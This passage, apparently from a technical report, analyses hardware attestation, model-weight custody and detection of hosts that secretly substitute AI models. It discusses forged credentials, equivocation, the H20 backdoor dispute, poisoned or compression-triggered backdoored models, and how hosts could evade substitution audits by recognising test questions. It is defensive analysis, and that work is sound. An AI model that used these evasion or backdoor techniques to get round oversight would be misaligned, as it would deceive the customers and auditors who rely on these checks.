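The importing state could rely less on the chips by attaching its own devices to the other state's clusters. Baker and colleagues describe network taps that record the data passing between chips or servers, and both states would inspect the taps before installing them. One tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to record random samples or analyse the data as it arrived. Baker and colleagues describe working out from those recordings whether a cluster ran only the declared job as another unsolved problem.

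## When one party both issues and checks

A state that imports AI chips may depend on one company to certify the chips' keys, publish their reference values and check their evidence. A developer that rents a server with NVIDIA GPUs can be in much the same position. The worry about a company with this much control can be stated as an argument:

1. The party can create a credential that passes the check.
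2. The party also decides whether the credential passes.
3. Nobody else has evidence that would contradict the credential.
4. So the party can read or alter whatever it certifies without anyone finding out.

The conclusion is true of some alterations. It doesn't follow for reading, because a false credential alone doesn't give anyone the weights.

### Creating a credential that passes

Any issuer can create a false credential of the kind it signs, whether or not it also checks them, so this danger isn't specific to combining the roles. For example, a developer can sign a manifest for any weights it likes.

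An intruder could gain the same power without the maker's knowledge. Birkholz and colleagues note that the secrecy of a signing key generated outside the chip depends on physical protection, which might be a secure area in silicon or just a locked building. If the chip generates its own key, the factory still has to make sure it certifies the chip's own public key, or an attacker could substitute a different key and get a real certificate for it.

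### Deciding whether it passes

A verifier decides only for the relying parties that have chosen to trust it. A key broker can stop accepting a verifier's results, or refuse to release a key until a second verifier agrees.

Relying parties often leave the decision to the chip maker, as they do in NVIDIA's recommended set-up for Trustee. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centres, also checks the integrity of GPUs using the company's own attestation service and reference values.

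A relying party can ask the verifier for evidence of its own integrity, but this may not help much. Eisoldt and colleagues found that Microsoft's Azure verifier runs in an SGX enclave and includes its own evidence in its certificate. But the verifier's source code is closed, so customers can't work out the expected measurement themselves and have to compare the reported one with a value from Microsoft. That comparison could reveal that an intruder had changed the verifier, but not that Microsoft had built a dishonest one and published the matching value.

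### Having the only evidence

The way evidence is delivered partly determines whether anyone else has it. In the passport model, the relying party may see only the verdict. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence, so it can save a copy and ask a different verifier to check it later.

A saved copy of the evidence helps only if it conflicts with the verdict. If a maker forged the evidence with a copied key, the saved copy looks exactly like real evidence, so the contradiction has to come from something the maker doesn't control, such as the cloud provider's record of which machines were running.

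Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss chips that would report their own location, for example by measuring how long messages take to reach servers around the world. Anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location, and so could a manufacturer that kept a copy of the key. Inspectors could detect a false location by visiting the data centre and counting the chips. Scher and Thiergart say that such inspections could begin immediately, though they require physical access.

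A forged credential does more damage by itself in compute reporting than in weight custody. If a maker forges a workload certificate, the regulator believes something false about a training run, which may be all the forger wanted. Someone who forges a credential to steal a model's weights still has to use it to get them.

### Reading and altering

The right to sign things doesn't give a party access to the data they describe. To read the weights, a party needs a route to them in unencrypted form:

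- It can get both the encrypted file and the key. A false attestation might win it the key, but not the file.
- It can get a program that leaks the weights onto the approved list, and have that program run on a genuine machine.
- It can get altered firmware onto the machine that runs the model, so that the hardware no longer keeps the memory private.

Suppose NVIDIA wanted the weights of a developer that runs its own key broker and rents Intel servers from a separate cloud provider. NVIDIA could invent a GPU and sign a pass for it, but the broker should also require evidence from the Intel processor, which NVIDIA can't sign. If NVIDIA got past the broker anyway, it would have the key but not the encrypted weights. It could instead sign firmware that copies the weights out of the GPU, but somebody would have to install it on the developer's machine and collect the copy. So even though NVIDIA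 both certifies and checks the GPU, it would need to get help from another company or break into one.

Altering something can take much less. Others have to accept the new version, and nobody outside the party's control can have a copy of the old digest. A developer that signs its own manifests already meets the first condition, and often meets the second because nobody thought to save the digest.

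The two also leave different traces. Reading the weights doesn't change the file, so every digest still matches afterwards. Any trace comes from gaining access, such as an unexpected entry in the key broker's log. If the party also controls that log, it can read the weights undetected.

Altering a model changes the file's digest, so anyone who saved the old digest can expose the change years later if they can compute the new one themselves or get it from a source they trust. Reading a model is less likely to leave proof, though a party that both issues and checks will often find it harder to read a model than to alter one.

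### What each combination of roles allows

The table applies this to the hospital's hosted model. It makes several assumptions:

- One chip maker endorses all the hardware, which makes forgery easier than on a server with chips from two makers.
- The key broker and the hospital both rely on a single verifier.
- The cloud operator stores the encrypted weights.
- The approved serving program rejects weights that don't have the developer's signature.
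- Everyone not named in a row is honest.

"Forging a record" here means producing a false attestation that a relying party accepts.

| Roles one party holds | Forge a record? | Read the weights? | Replace the weights? | Silently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorser | Yes, with a false or copied key, unless the verifier's own checks catch it | Only with the encrypted file, or with help installing altered firmware | No | A good forgery is silent, but using it to get the key leaves an entry in the broker's log |
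| Verifier | Yes, by signing a false verdict | Only with the encrypted file | No | Only if nobody else has the evidence. A key request also leaves a log entry |
| Endorser and verifier | Yes, both evidence and verdict | Only with the encrypted file, or with help installing altered firmware | No | The forgery is silent even if others keep the evidence. A key request still leaves a log entry |
| Verifier and key broker | Yes, by signing a false verdict | Yes, if it gets a copy of the encrypted file | No | Decryption is silent, but getting the file may leave a trace at the cloud operator |
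| Cloud operator and verifier | Yes, by signing a false verdict | Yes | Yes, by running a different program | Yes, unless the broker or the hospital demands the original evidence |
| All of them | Yes, both evidence and verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the hospital might notice different answers |

Combining the endorser and verifier removes a check, though it doesn't add a new way to reach the weights. When the roles are separate, the verifier can sign a false verdict but can't produce a chip's signature to support it. The endorser can forge the signature, but the verifier may have its own list of approved chips and reject the forgery. A party with both roles can forge the signature and sign a verdict that matches it.

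Combining the cloud operator and verifier is much more dangerous. The operator already has the encrypted file. It can start an ordinary server, sign a pass for it that includes the operator's own public key, and receive the model's key from the broker. The release would appear in the broker's log, but the entry would look like any other machine starting up. Once the operator has the key, it can also change the weights and encrypt them again. The approved program would reject the changed weights, so the operator would run its own program and sign a pass for that too.

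The broker can block this by asking for the original evidence and checking the chip's signature, which the operator can't forge. If the operator is also the endorser, even this check fails. The operator could forge evidence containing the old digest and tell the hospital that the original weights were still loaded. Even if the hospital had saved the right digest, it would see no difference.

Amazon's Nitro comes closest to the last row. Eisoldt and colleagues left Nitro Enclaves out of their comparison of cloud services because Amazon both makes the hardware and runs the cloud, and their threat model assumes that customers don't trust the provider. If a developer used Amazon's hardware and also let Amazon check the evidence and hold the model's key, Amazon would have every role in the table.

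The rows also apply to separate companies that cooperate, or that the same intruder controls.

### A developer that signs a changed model

The table treats the developer as honest, but the developer may be the one that changes the model. Suppose the developer signs its manifests as both builder and custodian, and runs the key broker. In March, it signs a manifest containing digest A, and the hospital tests the model on old patient records before putting it into use.

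In June, the developer compresses the weights to save money. The compressed weights have digest B, so the developer signs a new manifest and pins it at the broker. When the machines restart, the signatures are valid, the broker releases the key, and the serving program loads the weights. Every check passes because each one tests only whether the developer approved the weights.

The developer can already read its own weights, so the only question is whether it can change them without the hospital noticing. It can if the hospital checks only for a valid signature. If the hospital saved digest A and the machine's evidence includes a digest of the loaded weights, the hospital will notice the change. The developer could put a March date on the June manifest, since a signature doesn't prove when it was made, but the hospital would then have two different manifests with the same date, both signed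 by the developer.

With those manifests, the hospital could prove that the weights changed, but not that the change caused harm. The developer could call it a routine update, and that might be true. A contract that required notice of every new digest would avoid that argument, because an unannounced change would be a breach whatever its effects.

The same method could help with safety testing. Scher and Thiergart suggest confirming that an evaluator tested the right model by checking that the same code and weights run in the TEE during evaluation as during deployment or training. An evaluator who saved the digests from the test could then detect a later substitution. The evidence would need to cover more than the weights, though, because a developer can change a model's answers without changing the weights' digest by editing the standing instructions that the serving program adds to each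 request.

### A customer that keeps the evidence

A customer can use the chip maker's verifier and still keep some means of checking it. Suppose a developer sends its GPU evidence to NVIDIA's remote service but saves the evidence, the signed verdict and NVIDIA's signed reference files from that day. If NVIDIA had cheated, the developer could use these records to prove some kinds of cheating later, but not necessarily all.

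| What NVIDIA did | What the developer's saved copies contain |
|---|---|
| Passed a GPU whose firmware didn't match the reference values | A mismatch, together with NVIDIA's signed pass |
| Published a reference value for malicious firmware | A match, and the malicious firmware's digest under NVIDIA's signature |
| Forged the evidence with a copied key | A match, and nothing unusual |

The mismatch is the easiest to prove. The developer can repeat the comparison and show the result to a court or regulator, who can check all the signatures themselves. The developer also needs to show that the verdict and the evidence belong together, for instance by pointing out that both contain the same nonce.

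The malicious firmware is harder to expose because it passes every comparison. Someone would have to get a copy and work out what it does. If they did, NVIDIA couldn't easily deny having approved it, because NVIDIA's signature would be on the digest.

The saved copies don't help against a copied key. The developer might still find out from its own records, for example if the evidence came from a machine it never rented.

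NVIDIA wouldn't know which customers had saved their evidence, so signing a false verdict for a large number of them would be risky even if only a few had. It would be much safer to target one customer known to keep only the verdicts.

### Different versions for different customers

A party can also target one customer through equivocation, which means showing different signed versions of the same thing to different people. Suppose a developer with 1,000 customers gives 999 of them a manifest containing digest A, and gives the hospital a manifest with the same version number but containing digest B. Each customer finds a valid signature and can save its manifest without noticing anything wrong. The two manifests together would prove the equivocation, but the customers who hold them may never talk to each other.

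If the hospital compares its manifest with one from any other customer, the two signatures prove that the developer issued both. A comparison that leaves out the hospital would find nothing. If 100 customers chosen at random compared their manifests, the hospital would have only a 10% chance of being among them. A customer that thinks it could be a target should therefore compare manifests itself, if its contract allows it to share its own. A transparency log would let everyone compare their manifests against the same public record.

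Developers may have honest reasons to give customers different versions of a model, such as one trained further on a single customer's data. If each version has its own name, two digests under the same name are a clear sign that something is wrong.

A chip maker could do the same with reference values. Its server receives the network address of whoever requests a file, so the chip maker could send one customer a file that lists malicious firmware as good and send everyone else the normal file. The customer's local verifier would check the file's signature, match the firmware to the file and pass the machine. An auditor who later downloaded the public file would find nothing wrong with it.

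### The H20 dispute

Customers may also suspect that the chip itself has functions the maker hasn't disclosed. In 2025, this suspicion led to a dispute between NVIDIA and the Chinese government over the H20, an AI chip NVIDIA had designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The US government blocked sales of the H20 in April and lifted the block in July.

About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into or control a system. Citing unnamed American AI experts, the CAC said NVIDIA had mature technology to track, locate and remotely shut down its chips. It also referred to US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips.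 In May, two members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require mechanisms to detect smuggling.

According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) told Nvidia to submit proof as well as explanations. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons isn't normally a penalty under Chinese law, and that the CAC had not opened a formal security review. After the American memory maker Micron failed such a review in 2023, some Chinese companies that run critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

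NVIDIA told reporters that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. It repeated the denial in the blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* attributes to David Reber, the company's chief security officer. The post argues that a backdoor would help hackers. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

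The CAC's statement included no technical evidence of a backdoor. The German technology site Heise said in *"Sophisticated" backdoors* that it knew of no confirmation that the tracking and shutdown technology existed, and that it was unclear which experts the regulator meant. NVIDIA's post also included nothing outsiders could use to test its denial. The public record therefore doesn't establish that the H20 has a backdoor, and NVIDIA's word is the main evidence that it doesn't.

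Attestation couldn't have settled the dispute, which was over what NVIDIA had built and approved. At best, it would have shown that an H20 was genuine and running firmware NVIDIA had approved. Examining the chip's layers under a microscope, as Baker and colleagues propose for treaty inspections, would be a more relevant test, though inspectors would have to check the firmware too.

Even if the allegation were true, it wouldn't mean that NVIDIA could read its customers' models, because someone can locate a chip or switch it off without having access to its memory. NVIDIA's post also leaves open whether the company keeps copies of its chips' signing keys. With a copied key, it could forge evidence without a backdoor in the chip.

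The allegation had consequences even though it was unproven. In August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national security work. Business Standard, citing Reuters, reported that officials hadn't ordered companies to stop buying the chip. Officials were also concerned that the documents NVIDIA asks buyers to submit to the US government could contain client information.

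NVIDIA has since developed an optional monitoring service that sends data about customers' GPUs to an outside cloud service. When announcing it, NVIDIA repeated that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Customers install the monitoring program themselves and can read its source code, so checking what it sends is far easier than checking the chip's firmware.

### The case for combining roles

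There are good reasons to let a chip maker check its own chips. The maker knows what its firmware is supposed to do. An outside verifier would still rely largely on the maker's reference values and might add its own mistakes, such as Veraison's missing nonce check.

A maker that runs the verifier can also stop accepting a chip's signing key as soon as it learns that somebody has stolen it. A separate verifier that downloads revocation data once a day could go on accepting the stolen key for up to 24 hours. In a custody scheme, releasing the weights' decryption key to an attacker even once during that time could be enough to lose control of the weights for good.

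Combining roles can even reduce the number of ways to fail. Suppose each company has a 1% chance per year of a break-in that lets the attacker sign whatever it likes. If one company endorses the chips and another verifies them, an attacker can pass a false machine by breaking into either one, because a forged chip signature can fool an honest verifier and a false verdict doesn't need a chip signature. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one is:

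1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%.

If one company does both jobs and a single break-in compromises both, the chance is 1%. Splitting the roles has roughly doubled the risk.

Splitting responsibilities among parties prevents forgeries only where an attacker has to compromise several of them at once. If the relying party required two separate verifiers to agree, the chance that an attacker compromised both would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But both verifiers would still accept a forgery from the endorser, so the total risk would remain about 1%.

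These figures leave out detection, which is the better argument for separating issuing from checking. A verifier outside the maker's control keeps its own records, which may later expose a false certificate.

Some users don't need protection from the party that combines the roles. Eisoldt and colleagues mention companies that pool their data to develop drugs. These companies may care more about hiding their data from each other than from the cloud provider. If they all regard the provider as neutral, it could run both the machines and the verifier without defeating their purpose.

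Companies also have reasons not to abuse their position. NVIDIA argues that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities rather than create them, and that backdoors would destroy trust in American technology. A chip maker that stole one customer's model would risk its sales to all the others. This risk strongly deters misuse that leaves signed proof, such as equivocation, but it deters silent reading less because customers can't sue over a theft they don't discover.

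The customer also faces a legal risk. Eisoldt and colleagues point to the US CLOUD Act, under which the authorities can compel service providers to disclose data on their servers anywhere in the world. A cloud provider that also controlled the verifier could get the key and hand over readable weights, while one that stored the weights only in encrypted form and had no way to get the key could hand over only the encrypted file.

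## Sharing a file compared with hosting a model

The hospital's model has run on someone else's machines in every example above. The hospital could instead use a model whose weights the developer publishes as a file, and run it on its own servers. The hospital's records would never leave the building, and an outsider would have to break into the hospital's computers to change the model. The developer would give up control of the weights, since anyone with the file can read and copy them.

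### Signing and checking a file

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign a model. It works roughly as follows:

1. The publisher's signing program calculates a digest of every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens).
2. The program lists the digests in a manifest and signs it with the publisher's private key. Unlike a Weight Custody Manifest, this one contains no conditions for releasing a key.
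3. The publisher distributes the signature as a separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.
4. The hospital downloads everything, recalculates the digests, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

If anyone has changed even one weight since the publisher signed, the digests won't match. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop OMS, says NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it.

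The hospital has to know whose signature to expect. OMS accepts company certificates, self-signed certificates, and bare keys, so an attacker could alter a model and sign it with its own key. OMS also works with Sigstore, a signing service that links signatures to identities. In the example from Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person checking a model has to enter the signer's claimed identity and the provider that vouches for it.

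A valid signature doesn't show that the model is safe. If someone poisoned the training data, the publisher may have signed the poisoned weights without knowing. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites research on models that look harmless at full precision but misbehave once compressed, an attack that succeeded 88.7% of the time. A hospital that compressed a properly signed model to fit its hardware could trigger such an attack. The compressed file would also have a new digest, so the publisher's signature would no longer cover it.

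The publisher can also sign a changed version and call it an update. But the hospital still has the old file, so it can test the new version before switching, or never switch. The publisher could sign different files for different users, though users with different files would find out if they compared digests. It can't withdraw a file that people have already downloaded or make them install a safety fix.

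### What changes when someone else runs the model

A customer of a hosted model sends requests and gets answers, but never sees the weights. The host could substitute a smaller model, compress the weights to save money, retrain the model or edit its standing instructions. It could do so only for one customer, only at busy times, or only for a tenth of requests.

The host may be the developer, running its own model as a service, possibly on rented machines. It may also be a cloud provider that runs another company's model, either under contract or because the weights are public. The table compares both kinds of host with a signed file, assuming the hosts don't use attestation.

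| | Signed file | Developer runs its own model | Cloud provider runs another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the weights? | Everyone who has the file | The developer, and possibly the owner of any rented machines | The developer and the cloud provider |
| Who can alter the model the hospital uses? | The hospital | The developer | The cloud provider, or the developer through an update |
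| Who would notice? | The hospital, by recalculating the digest | The hospital, if the answers change enough | The hospital, or the developer if it tests the service |
| Can someone withdraw access? | No | Yes, the developer | Yes, the cloud provider, and the developer if it controls the key |
| Do all users get the same model? | They can compare digests | They can't tell directly | They can't tell directly |

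Some unofficial resellers appear to substitute other models for the ones they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where their answers come from. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints (addresses where a service offers a particular model) at three of the services. Eleven failed a test that identifies a model from its answers, and three more differed substantially from the official versions. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service but only about 37% through the resellers.

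These results don't show how often developers or large cloud providers substitute models. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it. An endpoint that passed could have switched models after the test.

### Detecting a substitute from its answers

Several research groups have tried to detect substitution using only a service's answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's model equality testing (2025) compares a sample of answers from the service with a sample from a trusted copy of the model, and estimates whether both could have come from the same source. But honest hosts use different software and settings, which also change the answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Cai and colleagues showed that simple comparisons can fail for this reason.

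Miao and colleagues' own test repeatedly asks a service to choose from a short list, for example of letters, numbers or colours. Every model returns some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted service. For each question it calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the two services answered in the same way. It then combines the five p-values:

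T = (1/5) × the sum of tan[π(0.5 − p)].

One question that clearly separates two models is enough for the test to tell them apart. A question with p = 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, while one with p = 0.001 adds about 318. If four questions had p = 0.5 and the fifth had p = 0.001, the combined p-value would be about 0.005, well below the test's limit of 0.05.

The researchers tried all 240 pairings of a claimed model and a substitute among 16 models, with 1,000 audits per pairing. The evidence of substitution was weakest when Tencent's Hy3 replaced Z.ai's GLM-5.3, but the average p-value was still about 0.005. An audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 US cents for the four models whose costs they analysed. But the substitute answered every request in these audits, which is the easiest case to detect. Changing the settings could also make an honest service fail the audit.

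Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, looked for hosts that replace only some answers. Their auditor runs its own copy of the claimed model and measures how improbable that model finds each answer. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. Each answer's score is:

z = (total surprisal − expected total surprisal) ÷ standard deviation.

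The auditor first adjusts for temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, because an honest host may have changed it for every answer. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the test flagged a service if more than 5 out of 200 answers scored above 3. A host that replaced 10% of its answers would supply about 20 substitutes, and only some of them had to score above 3 for the test to flag it.

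Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 answers and simulated dishonest hosts by mixing answers from two models. None of the 26 endpoints they classed as honest failed more than 6.9% of its audits. With 200 requests per audit, the test caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but it did much worse in some of the other three.

| What the service did | How often a 200-request audit flagged it |
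|---|---|
| Replaced 10% of answers with those of another developer's model | 99–100% |
| Replaced 10% of short answers with those of the model's previous release, hosted by a third party | 33% |
| Replaced 10% of long answers with those of the previous release, hosted on its developer's platform | 0% |
| Gave short answers from weights compressed to 4 bits | At most 1.3% |
| Ran the right model but added its own standing instructions | 79% for short answers, 99% for long ones |

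Using more requests didn't help detect the previous release on its developer's platform. A 400-request audit caught it only 7% of the time, even when that release supplied a quarter of the long answers. An update from the same developer is one of the changes a customer is most likely to encounter.

The results for compression partly reflect Mei and colleagues' decision to calibrate the test to accept some compressed versions of a model, since legitimate hosts use them. A digest of the original file would not match any compressed version.

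Older methods did worse in the same study. Mei and colleagues tried adapted versions of model equality testing and of a test that ranks answers against reference answers, both calibrated to accept the same range of honest settings as their own test. Neither ever detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests. A separate check of model equality testing, with sampling closer to the original method, also detected no substitution, even when substitutes supplied 25% of the answers. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival test, but it suggests that the older methods work poorly once an auditor allows for ordinary differences between hosts.

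*API-TAIL* needs a copy of the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on models with public weights. Miao and colleagues' test needs only a trusted service to compare with, normally the developer's own. If the hospital suspects the developer, it has no such service. It could save the developer's answers to a set of questions in March and ask the same questions in June, but a difference would show only that something had changed, possibly the weights, the settings or the standing instructions.

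Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest host could evade the tests by recognising the questions and sending them to the real model. A host that cheated only the hospital would pass an audit run from anyone else's account, so the hospital would have to run the test from its own account. A model with a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase would probably pass all of these tests, because it would answer normally without the phrase.

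Some newer tests examine what a model does instead of what it writes. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies a model by which software tools it calls, and distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions in its evaluation. It also warns that text-based tests can falsely accuse honest providers. Many customers couldn't run tests like these. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that users of commercial services typically see a fixed interface and can't control the sampling settings.

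### Binding the weights to an answer

Attestation can give the hospital evidence about the weights. If the machine signs a digest of the weights together with digests of the request and the answer, the hospital can check that the weights' digest matches the one it saved earlier.

The simplest version of this idea doesn't need special hardware. Sharif proposes that the provider sign each answer along with a digest of the weights, the request and the time. The proposal was an individual draft submitted to the IETF that expired in October 2026. The signing keys lead back to the provider's own root key, so a dishonest provider could run a cheap model and sign the expensive model's digest. The format has a field for hardware evidence, but the draft's verification steps don't include checking it. The signature would still stop the provider from later denying its claim.

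*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a TEE to link a hosted model to its safety tests. The developer sends the TEE its encrypted model, and an auditor sends encrypted test questions and code. The TEE runs the tests and publishes a signed record containing the score and digests of the model and the tests. When a customer later uses the model, a TEE checks that the weights match the record and stops if they don't. Otherwise, it signs a statement linking the weights, the customer's request, the answer and the score.

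Their prototype ran three sets of test questions on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves couldn't use a GPU, which made the prototype slow and expensive:

| | Enclave, model compressed to 4 bits | Ordinary GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Score on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

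By these figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times instead matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using GPUs with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about five times.

The design lets a developer test a compressed model and then serve the full one, as long as a TEE has signed a record that the compressed model was made from the full one. That record does not establish that the two behave alike. The scores above differ by 7.5 percentage points, partly because of the compression.

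Customers of the prototype would also have to trust Amazon, which both makes and operates Nitro. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the tests on several makers' TEEs and letting each party choose which result to trust. But every additional TEE receives the weights and the test questions, and a flaw in any one TEE could leak both.

Duddu and He (*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, 2026) built a GPU-based system to let several parties get answers about each other's private documents without seeing the documents. For each answer, the system signs a digest that covers the weights, inputs, standing instructions and output. The hospital couldn't recognise secret instructions from their digest, but it could see whether the digest had changed, or compare it with one the developer had published.

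Duddu and He tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a server with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100. In an application that answers questions about a private document, signing answers with the hardware's own key added 0.07–0.13% to the running time. They reduced this to 0.003–0.005% by having the hardware certify a key inside the TEE once and signing later answers with that key.

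Most of the system's delay comes from preventing leaks. An answer took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds without this protection. A second model then took 8.6 seconds to check the answer for private information and, if necessary, another 29.4 seconds to rewrite it. Training the models to resist leaks also reduced their scores on unrelated questions by up to 5.3 percentage points. A hospital that wanted only evidence of which weights it was using could omit both the second model and this training.

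Users of this system must trust Intel and NVIDIA, and NVIDIA's remote service checks the GPU. Duddu and He's analysis excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing.

### The weights at startup and the weights later

Duddu and He's system calculates the digest of the weights once, when it starts, and reuses it for every answer. Calculating it took about a minute. Repeating that for a two-second answer would make the answer take roughly 30 times as long. At the same speed, calculating the digest for a model with 100 billion parameters would take about 12 minutes.

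The digest attached to an answer in the afternoon describes the weights that the program loaded in the morning. If an attacker used a flaw in the serving program to load different weights at noon, the program would still have the signing key and the morning's digest, so it could keep signing answers that looked correct. The hardware's evidence might not reveal the change either, because its measurements may date from startup.

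A signed answer means only that an approved program, which once loaded weights with digest A, reported using them for this answer. To confirm that it did use them, someone has to check that its code can't replace the weights after calculating the digest, add an extra set of weights on top, or send some requests to another model. The customer can do this if the source code is public and produces the approved measurement. Otherwise, the customer has to rely on someone who has seen the code.

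Restarting more often narrows the gap. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, each customer session gets a new enclave with empty memory, and the enclave checks the weights before it accepts any requests. An attacker who took over one session couldn't carry changed weights into the next. But copying the model into the prototype's enclave took up to two minutes, a long wait for a customer with one question. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid the gap by proving the computation itself, but these proofs are still far too slow for large language models.

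### Where the expected digest comes from

A signed digest is useful only if the hospital knows what the digest should be. If the hospital downloads the file, it can calculate the digest itself and run any tests it likes on the weights. Whether it can do this for a hosted model depends on who runs the model and whether the weights are public.

If a cloud provider runs a model with public weights, the hospital can download the developer's signed file, calculate its digest and compare it with the one in the attestation. This comes closest to the guarantee a shared file gives, because the hospital knows which weights the digest describes and can test them elsewhere. If the provider has compressed the weights, the digests won't match, and the hospital needs the provider to publish either the compressed version or a trustworthy record of how it was made.

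If a cloud provider runs a model with secret weights, the developer has to supply the digest. Attestation can then reveal whether the cloud provider has substituted other weights, and the developer can make the same check before releasing the key. The hospital still has to trust the developer about what the weights are.

A developer that runs its own model chooses the weights, supplies the digest and often approves the serving program. A saved digest can reveal later changes, but not whether the original model was what the developer claimed. An outside auditor can help by testing the model and publishing the digest with the results, as in *Attestable Audits*. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a similar conflict of interest for a public agency that runs its own model and maintains the list of approved digests. It recommends that an independent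 body, such as a regulator, maintain the list instead.

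## What a cloud provider can still reach

A hospital that rents a public model from a cloud provider can compare the digest in the machine's attestation with one it calculated itself. The comparison is useful only if the provider can't compromise the machine that reports the digest. Confidential computing is supposed to guarantee this. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data.

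The separation is less clean than that, because a cloud provider usually runs the hypervisor (the software that divides a server into virtual machines) and also has physical possession of the server. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, point out that AMD's design treats the provider as untrusted in the first role but trusted in the second.

### The provider's software inside the machine

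On AMD SEV-SNP, the hypervisor never has the key to a virtual machine's encrypted memory. But the cloud provider usually supplies the firmware that starts the virtual machine. This firmware runs inside the protected area, so encryption doesn't stop it from reading that memory.

The chip's evidence includes a digest of the firmware, but a customer can reproduce that digest only if the provider publishes the source code. Otherwise the customer has to compare it with a value from the provider, and a match doesn't show what the firmware does.

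In March 2025, Eisoldt and colleagues reviewed how far customers of Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud could check such things for themselves. They chose the three for their market share, and compared five services that run on AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX. Their criteria fell into three groups:

- **Identity:** whether the evidence ties to one particular virtual machine, so that nobody can swap in another.
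- **Measurements:** what the evidence covers at startup and later, who records it, and whether the customer can reproduce it.
- **Trusted components:** which parts the customer can verify, which it has to take on trust, and which it can replace.

The review assumed a hostile provider but perfect hardware, with no bugs or side channels, so the gaps it found are in the design of the services. Fixing bugs wouldn't close them.

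| Service | Can the customer get evidence straight from the chip? | Can the customer reproduce the firmware's digest? | Does the evidence cover the operating system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure virtual machine (AMD) | No, only a stored copy | No | Yes, if the customer trusts Microsoft's software to record it |
| Azure containers (AMD) | Yes | No | Yes, but its source is closed |
| AWS virtual machine (AMD) | Yes | Yes | No |
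| Google virtual machine (AMD) | Yes | No | No |
| Google virtual machine (Intel) | Yes | No | Yes, if the customer trusts Google's firmware to record it |

None of the five let a customer attest every component it had to trust. In each case the customer had to trust the cloud provider as well as the chip maker.

Both of Google's services used closed firmware. The Intel version had the most complete evidence of the five, with records of the operating system's loader and kernel and the software started later. But Google's firmware made those records, so malicious firmware could have recorded whatever a customer expected to see.

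Amazon had the opposite problem. Its firmware was open source and customers could reproduce the digest, but the chip measured only the firmware. Amazon also modified every disk image with a closed-source tool before launch, including images that customers had built themselves. Customers couldn't export the modified image, so they couldn't have calculated the right digest even if the chip had measured the operating system. Amazon offered a virtual security chip that could record more, but it ran outside the protected machine, under the hypervisor's control.

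A key broker could have used the AMD evidence from AWS to confirm that the AMD chip was real and the firmware was the version Amazon published, but not to learn anything about the program that was about to receive the model weights.

It also left customers open to impersonation. If the evidence covers only the firmware, two virtual machines with the same firmware and different operating systems look identical. AMD lets a machine's owner attach an identity key at launch, which would help tell such machines apart, but none of the AMD services allowed this. Only Google's Intel machines had measurements detailed enough to identify a particular virtual machine.

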